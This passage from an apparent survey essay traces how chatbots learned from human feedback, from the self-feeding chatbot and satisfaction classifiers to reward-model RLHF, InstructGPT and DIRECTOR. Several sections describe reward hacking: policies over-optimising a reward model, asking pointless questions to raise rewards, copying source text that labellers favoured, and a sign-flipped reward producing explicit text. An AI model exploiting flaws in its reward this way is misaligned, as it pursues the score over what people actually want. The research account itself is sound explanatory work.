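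Choosing among 20 messages is much easier than the bot's real task of choosing among 127,712. With 10,000 candidates, the model trained on 20,000 human-human examples ranked the true reply first in only 0.8% of cases. Adding the deployment examples raised this to 2.0%, and it raised the share of cases with the true reply in the top 100 from 16.2% to 25.0%. With the full human-human data, adding them raised first-place accuracy from 2.5% to 2.8%. A list of 10,000 messages may contain many good replies besides the one the person wrote, so these low figures don't mean that nearly all the bot's replies were bad.

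The choice of network affected the score more than the deployment examples did. On the original PersonaChat test set, the best earlier model without profiles had scored 34.9. Hancock and colleagues' Transformer reached 49.6 when trained on human-human conversations alone, and adding the deployment examples raised its score to 51.7.

### Detecting a dissatisfied partner

The cycle depends on the chatbot asking for feedback at the right times. Hancock and colleagues compared the classifier with the hand-written patterns and with a method based on the bot's own uncertainty, which predicts a mistake when the top-ranked reply has a low probability. Precision is the share of flagged messages that came from a dissatisfied partner, recall is the share of messages from dissatisfied partners that the method flagged, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

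| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| Hand-written patterns | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, 1,000 ratings | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Classifier, 5,000 ratings | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Classifier, 40,000 ratings | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

The uncertainty method's score of 0.56 overstates how well it works. With a recall of 0.99, the method flags almost every message, so its precision is about the proportion of dissatisfied messages in the test set, a little under 40%. A program that asked for feedback after every reply would score about the same. When Hancock and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.5, the uncertainty method found only 4% of the dissatisfied messages. One reason is that a model can be uncertain because several replies are good. For example, it may give similar probabilities to saying it loves seafood and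 saying it hates seafood, when either reply would be acceptable.

More ratings made the classifier more precise but did not help it find more complaints. Recall was 0.84 with both 1,000 and 40,000 ratings. Most of the remaining 16% of bad replies probably drew responses that did not sound like complaints, in which case no amount of training on the text would reveal them.

Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, examined 60,000 of the released human-bot conversations for errors and users' reactions. They used a language model to find messages similar to known complaints, which flagged about 27% of the conversations. In 100 of the flagged conversations, they counted 92 errors by the bot, and in 88 cases the user objected or asked what the bot meant. The satisfaction classifier was supposed to keep such messages out of the human-bot data, but many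 seem to have got past it. Some may appear only in the context, however, and not as the target.

In 100 conversations that the search had not flagged, Petrak and colleagues found 46 errors, 35 of which users ignored. This sample leaves out the most obvious complaints, so it exaggerates how often users stay silent. But unpaid users seem to be similarly tolerant. In *Understanding and predicting user dissatisfaction in a neural generative chatbot*, See and Manning (2021) found that only 8 of 53 errors by a public Alexa bot drew an immediate complaint.

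The classifier's task was also easier than it would be with a current chatbot. Hancock and colleagues' bot made glaring mistakes, and removing the replies rated 2 took out many borderline cases. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction with ChatGPT from 824 messages whose writers had reported which replies they disliked. About 17.8% of the messages followed a disliked reply, so random guessing would score about 17.8% on their measure, a kind of average precision. The best methods scored about 33%. One of the dissatisfied messages was just "SHORTER", which is easy to read as an ordinary request. The dataset is small, but the result suggests that the high F1 of 2019 depended partly on how bad the bot was.

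### Why the bot could not learn from its own replies

If the classifier can tell when a partner is content, it seems natural to treat the bot's reply before a contented message as a good one and train on it. This would be reward-based imitation (RBI) with the classifier in place of the reward. See and Manning even describe the self-feeding chatbot as working this way, but in fact its targets are always human messages. Hancock and colleagues did try the bot's own replies, and the results were poor:

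| Examples added | 20,000 human-human | 131,000 human-human |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 44.7 |
| 32,000 bot replies with $\hat{s}$ above 0.5 | 22.7 | 40.4 |
| 33,000 bot replies, unscreened | 19.3 | 39.0 |

Screening the replies improved results by 3.4 points in the first column and 1.4 in the second, but training on even the screened replies was still far worse than leaving them out.

In one exchange from the logs, a worker asks the bot which subject is best, after a question about school. The bot answers that it has no cats but does have a couple of dogs. The worker politely goes along and asks, "so, you like dogs a lot?" The classifier finds no dissatisfaction. If the bot trained on its own reply, it would learn to answer questions about school subjects by talking about dogs. The human-bot example from the same exchange is harmless because its target is the worker's question about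 dogs, which is a sensible response to someone who has just mentioned them.

RBI worked for Li and colleagues because a reward of 1 guaranteed that the answer was correct. The absence of a complaint is much weaker evidence that a reply was good, particularly when the partner overlooks errors. The bot had also already ranked its chosen reply first, so imitating a good one changes little, while imitating a bad one makes the bot more confident in an error that it might otherwise have unlearned.

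Hancock and colleagues then tried to identify the best replies. They trained a new classifier on more than 34,000 examples to separate replies rated 5 from those rated 1 to 3, but it was not accurate enough to improve the bot. Even when it had to find only 10% of the replies rated 5, its precision was at most 0.70, so at least three in ten of the replies it selected were rated 3 or lower.

Good replies are harder to detect than bad ones because people don't usually comment on them. The conversation just continues, and it can do so in many different ways. To identify a good reply, the classifier would have to distinguish suitable replies from unsuitable ones, which is the task the bot itself is being trained to do. Complaints are much more alike, since in most of them users express confusion or say that the bot did not answer. Some workers also rated replies generously, which may have made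 good replies even harder to detect. In one sample conversation, every reply received a 4 or a 5.

### The classifier selects data and is never maximised

The satisfaction score resembles the output of a reward model, in that a network trained on human ratings judges how well the bot is doing. The difference is in how training uses it. For the human-bot examples, the total loss is

$$L_{HB} = -\sum_{(x, y)\,:\,\hat{s} > 0.5} \log P(y \mid x)$$

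The score only determines which examples enter the sum. A message with a score of 0.51 counts as much as one with 0.99. The ranking model has separate weights and is trained only to predict what people said, so its loss does not favor replies that would get a high satisfaction score. In reward-model RLHF, by contrast, the policy is trained to achieve a high score.

This limits the damage that a faulty classifier can do. Suppose it mistakes every mention of dogs for a sign of satisfaction. A policy trained to maximise the score would learn to talk about dogs, whereas the self-feeding chatbot would only collect a few complaints about dogs among its 60,000 imitation targets. A false alarm also does little harm, because the bot asks an unnecessary question but usually still gets a usable suggestion.

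The experiments partly support this. When Hancock and colleagues added the dissatisfied messages to the human-bot data, the score fell by 1.2 points with 20,000 human-human examples and by 0.6 with 131,000. With 20,000, most of the 5.1-point gain from human-bot examples would have remained without screening. With 131,000, the score would have been about 44.4, slightly below the 44.7 without human-bot examples. Screening was therefore useful, but the classifier's main function was to decide when to ask for feedback.

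The same design makes poor use of the ratings. A reward model can score two possible replies, and training can then push the bot towards the better one. The self-feeding chatbot never learns that the toothpick reply was bad, because neither kind of example marks it as something to avoid. It learns only from what people said or suggested, so it has no direct way to become better at conversation than they are. Later researchers gave such classifiers a larger role. See and Manning used predicted dissatisfaction to choose between possible replies, and *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) describes a system that uses a satisfaction classifier to find bad replies and then rewrites them.

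### Paid partners and a test without conversations

Hancock and colleagues stress that people only had to talk naturally to the deployed bot, without assigning scores. But the classifier first needed numerical ratings from workers, though only a modest 1,000. The hand-written patterns could have replaced these ratings, but they would have missed about three quarters of the complaints. A better bot would probably need new ratings, since people would complain about different things.

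The "users" were also paid workers, told to talk as they would to somebody they had just met. They stayed for ten turns and answered the bot's requests because that was their job. The experiment does not show how many ordinary users would explain to a chatbot what it should have said, twice or more in one short conversation, or how many would leave. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, including Weston, made the same criticism in *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (2020) and studied people who were playing a game for fun instead.

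*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition in which volunteers from the public chatted with the best entries through Facebook Messenger and Telegram. So many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or off-task that the organisers disregarded the results. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and then rated the bot 5 out of 5. The self-feeding chatbot has no protection against such conversations, because it learns to imitate any message that doesn't sound like a complaint.

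ConvAI2 also supplied Hancock and colleagues' main test set, and its results show that a higher hits@1/20 score doesn't guarantee a more enjoyable conversation. The Hugging Face team's model ranked the true reply first in 80.7% of cases, with access to the profiles, while the Lost in Conversation team's model did so in 17.1%. But workers who talked to the models and rated their enjoyment from 1 to 4 gave Lost in Conversation an average of 3.11 and Hugging Face 2.68. Dinan and colleagues tentatively attribute Hugging Face's lower rating to its model asking too many questions. In 100 conversations, the model began a reply with a question word 107 times, compared with 12 times for people. A test on single replies can't detect this, because two humans wrote all the preceding messages.

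Nobody rated conversations with the retrained self-feeding chatbot in this way. People would probably have noticed an improvement from the 9.4-point gain with little human-human data, but it is much harder to say whether they would have noticed the 1.6-point gain with the full data. Dinan and colleagues thought that training on any of the automatic measures would make a bad model better, but they doubted that the measures could distinguish models of similar quality. The test may also have missed some benefits, because human-bot examples show how people respond to a bot's strange remarks, which is of little use in predicting a conversation between two people.

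Hancock and colleagues imagined a bot that would eventually collect a hundred times as many examples as it started with. They retrained their own bot once while collecting feedback, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens over many rounds. The human-bot examples were already giving diminishing returns. With 60,000 or more human-human examples, adding 60,000 human-bot examples helped no more than adding 20,000.

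Imitating the partner also depends on both sides having the same role, as they do when strangers chat. An assistant that imitated users asking for recipes would learn to ask for recipes rather than provide them. Hancock and colleagues were unsure whether human-bot examples would be useful when the roles differ, but expected that suggestions about what the bot should have said would still work.

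## The reward-model route, from 2017 to InstructGPT

The self-feeding chatbot's satisfaction classifier scores a reply by how the person reacted to it, so it can't score a reply that nobody has answered yet. A reward model needs only the context and the reply, so once it has been trained on human judgements, it can score any number of new outputs without anyone reading them. Researchers at OpenAI, at first with colleagues at DeepMind, built RLHF on this idea in four papers between 2017 and 2022. Paul Christiano co-wrote all four, as Weston did the FAIR papers.

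### Comparing clips of robots and games

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) studied goals that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The robot may need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, which is more than anyone can watch, so they trained a second network to predict a person's judgements and used its predictions as rewards.

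Three processes run at the same time. The policy controls the robot and learns to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. The program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot's recent behaviour, and a person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to say. The reward model keeps training on all the comparisons collected so far.

The reward model gives a score to each moment in a clip, and $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the totals for clips A and B. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the totals into a probability that a person will prefer A:

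$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training reduces the logistic loss, which measures how little probability the model gave to the person's actual choice:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose the totals are 2 for A and 1 for B. The model predicts a probability of $\sigma(1)$, or 73%, that the person will prefer A. If the person chooses A, the loss is 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a larger correction, raising B's total and lowering A's. As with chess ratings, the prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so 102 and 101 would give the same probability.

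With 700 comparisons per task, the policy did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as one trained on the true reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a researcher's time. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The policy trained on human feedback did better than one trained on the game's own score in the driving game Enduro, because people gave credit for getting closer to the car ahead, but in Qbert it never got past the first level. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run.

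The reward model was reliable only for the kind of behaviour it had been trained on. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

### Rewards read from users' reactions

In 2019, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to obtain rewards for a chatbot without asking anyone to judge it. They argue in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* that explicit feedback, such as the button presses used by Christiano and colleagues, does not scale. They collected 14,232 exchanges on a website where people chatted with more than 40 different bots, and computed rewards from the text afterwards. A bot earned reward when the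 user wrote messages with a positive tone, typed more words, stayed longer, or laughed, as measured by counting "ha". It also earned some reward for matching the user's meaning and for asking questions.

This work falls between the two routes. As with the self-feeding chatbot, the signal comes from the partner's ordinary messages, but the program reduces it to a number that the policy is trained to maximise. The training method, Q-learning, estimates how much future reward will follow each possible next word. Like forward prediction (FP), it predicts the person's reaction, but only as a number derived from their words rather than the words themselves.

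Maximising these rewards directly made the bots worse. One asked a question at every turn, such as "where did you say to me?", and always used the maximum of 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks). Jaques and colleagues prevented this by penalising the bot for moving away from its original language model. Bots trained with the penalty became cheerful and polite. Mechanical Turk workers rated the bots on five seven-point scales. The best version with the penalty averaged a total of 14.7 points, while the best without it averaged 11.9.

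According to a footnote, the trained bots drew more positive reactions from users than the starting model did, but they did not get higher quality ratings. The penalty therefore kept reinforcement learning from ruining the bots, but the ratings give no evidence that learning from reactions improved them.

Explicit feedback on the same website did no better. Users could vote individual replies up or down but seldom did. A bot trained only on the votes scored 13.0, while one trained only on the tone of users' messages scored 15.4. The margins of error are about 1.5 points, so the difference is uncertain.

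### A language model and a penalty for drifting

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) combined the comparisons from the work on robots with the penalty from Jaques and colleagues. They applied both to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters that OpenAI had trained to predict text from the web. Labellers chose the best of four texts, and the reward model started as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that output a single number.

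With $x$ as the prompt, $y$ as the text, $\pi$ as the policy and $\rho$ as the starting model, the policy trains to maximise

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The second term is the drift penalty. On average it equals $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has become ten times as likely as the starting model to write a certain summary, the penalty is $0.1 \times \ln 10$, or about 0.23 points. A slightly better summary can make up for that. But if the policy almost always writes a string of nonsense that the starting model would write with probability $e^{-100}$, the penalty is about 10 points, which is probably more than any error in the reward model could add to the score. Without the penalty, a policy that Ziegler and colleagues trained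 to write positive text ended up producing strings like "easily easily easily!"

The formula also determines the best possible policy, which is

$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

This policy shifts the starting model's probabilities towards higher-scoring texts. With $\beta = 0.5$, scoring one point higher than another text multiplies a text's odds relative to it by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A text that the starting model would practically never write stays almost as unlikely unless its score is extremely high. The method therefore depends on a starting model that already produces good texts some of the time.

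Ziegler and colleagues trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a relative of REINFORCE that limits how much each update can change the policy.

Five thousand comparisons were enough to train GPT-2 to continue stories in a happier or more descriptive style. Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively. Summaries were less successful, even with 60,000 comparisons. The policy learned mainly to copy sentences from the source, which the labellers rewarded but the researchers did not want. Labellers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the policy's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for accuracy by looking for copied text, which is quick.

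### Summaries and over-optimisation

A year later, much of the same team returned to Reddit posts with larger models and better labels. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) gave their labellers detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers' choices matched their own. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The labellers made 64,832 comparisons.

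Labellers preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter policy to the human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred those by a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, 43% of the time. Part of the policies' advantage came from having learned to write longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, correcting for length lowered the preference rate by about five points, to about 65%.

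Stiennon and colleagues also tested how far a policy can safely raise its score. They trained a series of policies on an early version of the reward model, each with a weaker drift penalty, and had labellers compare the results with human summaries. The summaries improved at first. With further optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising while the labellers' opinion fell, until the higher-scoring summaries were the ones labellers liked less. This effect, called reward over-optimisation, occurs because the reward model only approximates the labellers' judgement, based on a limited set of summaries. Training a policy for high scores therefore produces good summaries, but also summaries that the reward model overrates.

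One of the reward model's errors was a bias towards longer summaries. The researchers asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited version higher. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from summaries to almost any request that a customer might type. The result was InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and training had three stages:

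1. The contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. Each ranking yields between 6 and 36 pairs, and the reward model trained on these with the logistic loss.
3. The policy answered about 31,000 further prompts and trained with PPO on the reward model's scores, minus the drift penalty. No person judged these answers.

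Ouyang and colleagues describe the last stage as a bandit problem, with one answer and one reward per prompt. The film experiments of Li and colleagues had the same setup, but their reward came from comparing the answer with a known correct one. Replacing that comparison with a reward model lets the method also handle requests that have no single correct answer, such as writing a story about a frog.

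Labellers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Both results combine the effects of the written answers and the rankings. The rankings contributed, since labellers also preferred the final models to models fine-tuned only on the written answers.

### The toothpick reply as a comparison

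When the self-feeding chatbot answered a question about its last mistake by talking about a toothpick business, the worker objected and then made a suggestion. In the InstructGPT pipeline, the model would write several replies to the same question, and a labeller who had taken no part in the conversation would rank them. In an invented example, the labeller ranks "i forgot my sister's birthday" above a reply about toothpicks. Training then raises the reward model's score for the birthday reply and lowers its score for the toothpick reply. With enough similar comparisons, the reward model learns to give higher scores to replies that address the question. In the third stage, the policy might get a question about the last film it saw, and the reward model would score its reply without human help.

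The policy therefore learns to avoid replies like the one about toothpicks, which the self-feeding chatbot could not learn to do. The method also doesn't depend on recognising a complaint. The satisfaction classifier missed the worker's objection to the remark about air conditioning, but a labeller would have ranked that remark low.

However, the pipeline cannot use anything the worker wrote after the bad reply. The objection explains what was wrong and the suggestion describes a better reply, but a ranking contains neither. If every reply on the labeller's screen ignored the question, the labeller would have to pick the least bad one and could not tell the model what was missing.

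### How the signals differ

| | Forward prediction | Self-feeding chatbot | Jaques and colleagues | Reward-model RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people provide | Replies such as "No, the answer is kitchen" | Ordinary messages, and suggestions on request | Ordinary messages | Choices between outputs, or rankings |
| Who provides it, and when | The teacher, straight after the answer | The chat partner, during the conversation | The chat partner, during the conversation | A hired labeller, afterwards |
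| What the policy learns from | The words of the reply | The words of the message or suggestion | A number computed from the reaction | A score fitted to the choices |
| Can it score a new output? | Only by the network's own confidence | No | Yes, by estimating future reward | Yes |
| Typical failure | Collapses when mistakes become rare | Imitates complaints it has missed | Pursues the reward with pointless questions | Exploits errors in the reward model |

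Weston's forward-prediction network estimates how likely the teacher is to say "that's right" after a given answer. This estimate depends on the answer only through the network's own probability for it, so using it as a reward would just repeat how confident the network already was. A separate reward model can score an answer differently from the policy's own confidence in it. Ziegler and colleagues tried to have the reward model and the policy share weights but could not make it work, because the reward model had at most 60,000 human judgements while the policy had two million training episodes.

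A choice between two outputs provides at most one bit of information, and less if labellers are inconsistent. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If each labeller independently picks the better output 84% of the time, which would produce that rate of agreement, a comparison provides a little over a third of a bit. A full ranking of nine outputs provides up to 18 bits but takes much longer. The correction "No, the answer is kitchen" provides 2.6 bits when there are six rooms, and the name of one film among 43,000 database entries provides about 15.

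These figures don't show which signal is more efficient. A correction requires someone who knows the answer and a learner that can extract it from the sentence, and it usually helps with only one question. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues typically needed only three to five seconds per comparison, and the reward model applied what it learned from these comparisons to thousands of hours of behaviour.

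FP and reward-model RLHF both fail because the policy changes the data it learns from, but under opposite conditions. FP collapsed in Li and colleagues' experiments when the learner became so accurate that the teacher had little left to correct. A reward model becomes unreliable when the policy gets so good at earning reward that its outputs no longer resemble the ones people judged. New comparisons and drift penalties help with the second problem, but only if the labellers reward the right things. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes hedged when it should have answered plainly. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was because they had told labellers to reward humility.

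A programming error can also make the reward favour the outputs people rate lowest. In an overnight training run by Ziegler and colleagues, an error reversed the sign of the reward, but the policy still stayed close to natural language. By morning the model was writing only sexually explicit text, because labellers had been told to rate such text very low.

### What the RLHF papers cite

Christiano and colleagues cite none of the FAIR work. They present their method as extending earlier research on learning from preferences, most of it in robotics and simple simulations. They do cite a 2012 paper on learning dialogue control from preferences, apparently the one whose approach Su and colleagues considered too costly to scale.

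Ziegler and colleagues cite two of the FAIR papers. They mention the self-feeding chatbot as an alternative to reinforcement learning, and accurately describe it as asking people what it should have said and then continuing supervised training. They also cite Li and colleagues when recommending that human data be collected in batches. Their own system had updated the policy and collected labels at the same time, which made it hard to debug and let poor labels through. They write that Li and colleagues "reached similar conclusions", which suggests that the 2016 paper confirmed a lesson they had already learned. Stiennon and colleagues then switched to batches.

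The two later papers list the self-feeding chatbot among work that used human feedback as a reward. That is wrong, because Hancock and colleagues trained their bot only to predict what people wrote. Ouyang and colleagues say that such work influenced RLHF for language models, but their list is almost identical to the one in Stiennon and colleagues' paper and may have come from there. They do not cite either of the 2016 papers by Li and colleagues.

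Stiennon and colleagues support their choice of comparisons over ratings by citing ACUTE-EVAL, a 2019 paper Weston co-wrote about judging chatbots by comparing whole conversations. The clearest contribution from dialogue research is the drift penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both credit to Jaques.

The OpenAI researchers knew some of the FAIR work by 2019, but there is no sign that they took the central parts of their method from it. Citations are imperfect evidence of influence, since researchers can absorb an idea without citing it or cite a paper they barely used.

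### Why this route became standard

The researchers give several reasons for their choices, most consistently that people find it easier to compare than to rate. Christiano and colleagues report this from experience rather than from a measurement. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but found that good labellers used the scale differently from one another, that their standards shifted as the policy improved, and that people who were not really trying were hard to detect when most scores were 7s and 8s.

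Christiano and colleagues also wanted to save human time. They estimate that with a reward model, people had to judge about a thousandth as much as they would have without one. Five thousand comparisons for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

Stiennon and colleagues also argue against imitation. Standard training on human-written text does not distinguish a made-up fact from an unusual synonym, and it teaches the model to reproduce bad examples as well as good ones. A score for the whole output can reflect what readers care about. The argument also applies to the self-feeding chatbot, which gave equal weight to every message it imitated.

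These reasons explain why the researchers chose comparisons over ratings or imitation. We can only infer why the field followed them rather than the FAIR group, but timing probably had a lot to do with it. The FAIR learners chose from fixed lists of answers and used small networks trained on little text. By 2019 GPT-2 could write fluent paragraphs. A model like that suits comparisons well because it can produce several plausible answers to any prompt, some better than others. Comparisons would teach an untrained generator very little, since most of its answers would be nonsense. A pretrained model also gives the reward model a basic understanding of language from the start.

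Hiring labellers also helped, because a company can train them, check their work and have them judge answers to any prompt, even before the product has users. FAIR's researchers relied mostly on paid workers too, but they aimed to learn from ordinary users, who might be silent, careless or hostile. Reinforcement learning also added little computation for a company that was already training large models. For the largest InstructGPT model, it took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3.

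None of these papers shows that comparisons teach a model more than written feedback does. Showing this would require giving both signals to the same model, with the same amount of human time. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford even the simpler test of spending their labelling budget on high-quality demonstrations instead. InstructGPT's success shows that comparisons worked in combination with other things, including a large pretrained model and written answers.

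Later methods suggest that not every part of reward-model RLHF was essential. *InstructionCP* (2024) lists *Direct Preference Optimization* and *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* among the alternatives. The first keeps the Bradley-Terry comparisons but trains the policy on them directly, with no separate reward model. The second needs only a judgement of whether each output is desirable, which is close to the 1s and 0s used in the 2016 dialogue work.

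The OpenAI researchers also proposed collecting feedback other than comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labellers to describe what was wrong with a summary or to correct it, since two people who disagree about the worst flaw may still agree that each has found a real one. Stiennon and colleagues proposed collecting edits and explanations. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons are "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal", and named edits and written critiques as alternatives.

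## Feedback from deployed chatbots and public users

Hancock and colleagues designed the self-feeding chatbot for ordinary users but tested it on paid workers. Over the next four years, Weston's group tried to learn from people who chose to talk to a bot, first in a game and then on a public website. By the end of that period, the group was also training reward models, so these projects allow some direct comparisons between the two approaches.

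### Learning from people who play for fun

LIGHT is a text game set in a medieval fantasy world. Shuster and colleagues paired each player with a bot, gave both of them characters to act, and trained the next version of the bot to imitate the players' lines. The self-feeding chatbot learned from satisfied partners in the same way, but LIGHT didn't use a satisfaction classifier. The game collected 230,992 lines for training from about 13,000 players. After two rounds of retraining, the bot ranked a player's actual line first among 20 candidates in 87.6% of cases, up from 81.6%. The researchers paid only for advertising, and each line cost about a fifth as much as one from a paid worker.

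Because players could leave whenever they liked, the researchers could measure enjoyment, which ConvAI2's automatic scores did not capture. After each short conversation, they recorded whether the player started another. Between 68% and 75% did, depending on the bot. Adding the players' lines to the training data raised this rate by 1.3 points (±0.7). Replacing the small model with one seven times as large lowered it by 3.2 points, although the large model contradicted itself less and stayed on topic more. Paid workers marked 5.3% of the large model's lines as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% of the small model's.

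### Several kinds of feedback on the same bots

Imitating the partner does not work for a bot that people ask for help. To study this case, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022), in *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, had 152 workers think up 1,108 tasks, such as choosing gravel for a driveway or finding small dog breeds for people with allergies. Workers then discussed these tasks with bots that could search the internet. The two main bots, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, had about three billion parameters each. BlenderBot 2 composes its reply directly from its search results, while SeeKeR first writes out the relevant information from them.

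After each reply, the worker marked it as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. If it was unsatisfactory, the worker described the problem in free text and then chose a cause. If the search was bad, the worker supplied a better query. If the bot had overlooked something in the results, the worker selected the relevant passage. For any other problem, the worker wrote a better reply. The bot continued from the corrected version so one mistake would not spoil the rest of the conversation. The whole collection has more than 14,000 dialogues and 210,000 messages, about half of them from the bots.

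Xu and colleagues could therefore train the same bot on different kinds of feedback about the same conversations. For free-text feedback, they trained the model to predict the worker's comment, as in the 2019 method. They used the better replies as targets for ordinary supervised learning, and the better queries and passages as targets for the steps where the bot had gone wrong (module feedback).

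Xu and colleagues used the satisfactory/unsatisfactory labels in three ways. Two use a 311-million-parameter reward model trained to predict the label from the conversation and the reply. In reranking, the bot writes several candidate replies and sends the one with the highest score. In the second method, which they call reward-based learning, the bot writes candidate replies for conversations in the training set and then trains on the highest-scoring ones. The third method, DIRECTOR, doesn't use a separate reward model.

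### DIRECTOR's second output

Standard language-model training can only make a text more likely, so it has no use for a reply that somebody marked as bad. *DIRECTOR* (2022) describes a model that can learn from such replies. It starts from Bayes' rule. Let $x_t$ be the next word and $x_{<t}$ the text so far. The probability of the word, given that the reply should be a good one, is

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}, \text{good}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; P(\text{good} \mid x_{<t}, x_t)$$

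The first factor is the probability that a language model normally computes for the next word. The second is a classifier's estimate of how likely the text is to be good if it continues with that word. A separate classifier would have to run once for every word in the vocabulary, at every step. DIRECTOR instead gives the language model a second output layer, or head, which estimates the second factor for all possible next words at once. Good replies train both heads, and bad replies train only the classifier head.

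Suppose somebody asks the bot about its favourite school subject, and the language model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.6 and "history" 0.4. If the classifier head rates them 0.1 and 0.8, the products are 0.06 and 0.32, and rescaling gives "history" a probability of 0.84. Reranking could choose a reply about history only if one of the finished candidates mentioned it.

### Corrections and ratings compared

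Workers then talked to the retrained bots and judged them in the same way. The table gives the share of replies without problems and then the average rating out of 5 at the end of the conversation.

| Feedback and method | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% / 3.09 | 49.3% / 3.52 |
| Binary labels, reranking | 36.1% / 3.00 | 53.7% / 3.55 |
| Binary labels, reward-based learning | 36.4% / 2.83 | not tested |
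| Free text | 37.0% / 3.22 | 51.3% / 3.55 |
| Binary labels, DIRECTOR | 37.8% / 3.07 | 55.5% / 3.48 |
| Corrected answers | 40.3% / 3.37 | 52.2% / 3.47 |
| Module feedback | 42.0% / 3.35 | 56.7% / 3.64 |
| Module feedback and binary labels, DIRECTOR | 47.0% / 3.38 | 59.1% / 3.73 |

Every kind of feedback increased the share of good replies. For BlenderBot 2, corrected answers helped more than binary labels did with any of the three methods. For SeeKeR, all three binary-label methods, including simple reranking, helped more than corrected answers. The experiment therefore does not establish which kind of feedback is better in general. All three binary-label methods also slightly lowered BlenderBot 2's final rating, even though they increased its share of good replies.

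Combining signals gave the best result on both bots. On BlenderBot 2, module feedback alone added 8.8 points, binary labels with DIRECTOR added 4.6, and the two together added 13.8. The combined gain was close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the bot learned different things from the labels and the module feedback. The gains overlapped more on SeeKeR, where they were 7.4 and 6.2 points separately and 9.8 combined.

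This is the closest any of the FAIR studies comes to comparing written feedback with a learned reward, but neither was at its strongest. Xu and colleagues' reward-based learning is similar to reward-based imitation (RBI), except that a reward model replaces the known answer. InstructGPT's algorithm also lowers the probability of low-scoring outputs. Its reward model was trained on rankings of several answers to the same prompt, while Xu and colleagues' was trained on one labelled reply at a time and was about a ninth the size of the bot. They also note that a better method might get more out of the free-text feedback.

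The amounts of feedback also differed, with 38,523 labelled bot replies but only 6,601 corrected answers in the first round of training data. Writing a corrected answer takes much longer than clicking a label, so the figures don't show which signal is a better use of a person's time. The researchers could also mix replies that workers had marked as good into the supervised training, so the binary labels may have contributed to the results in the corrected-answers row.

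A second round of feedback, collected from the improved bots, raised SeeKeR's scores again. On new tasks, its word overlap with reference replies rose from 20.9 to 21.5. But the second training set was nearly twice as large as the first, so the gain may come from the extra data rather than the newer bots.

Xu and colleagues expected that requests for detailed feedback would put off unpaid users, and that quick ratings or natural comments would suit a public bot better. Their best method relied on detailed feedback, so it would be the hardest to use outside a paid experiment.

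### BlenderBot 3 on a public website

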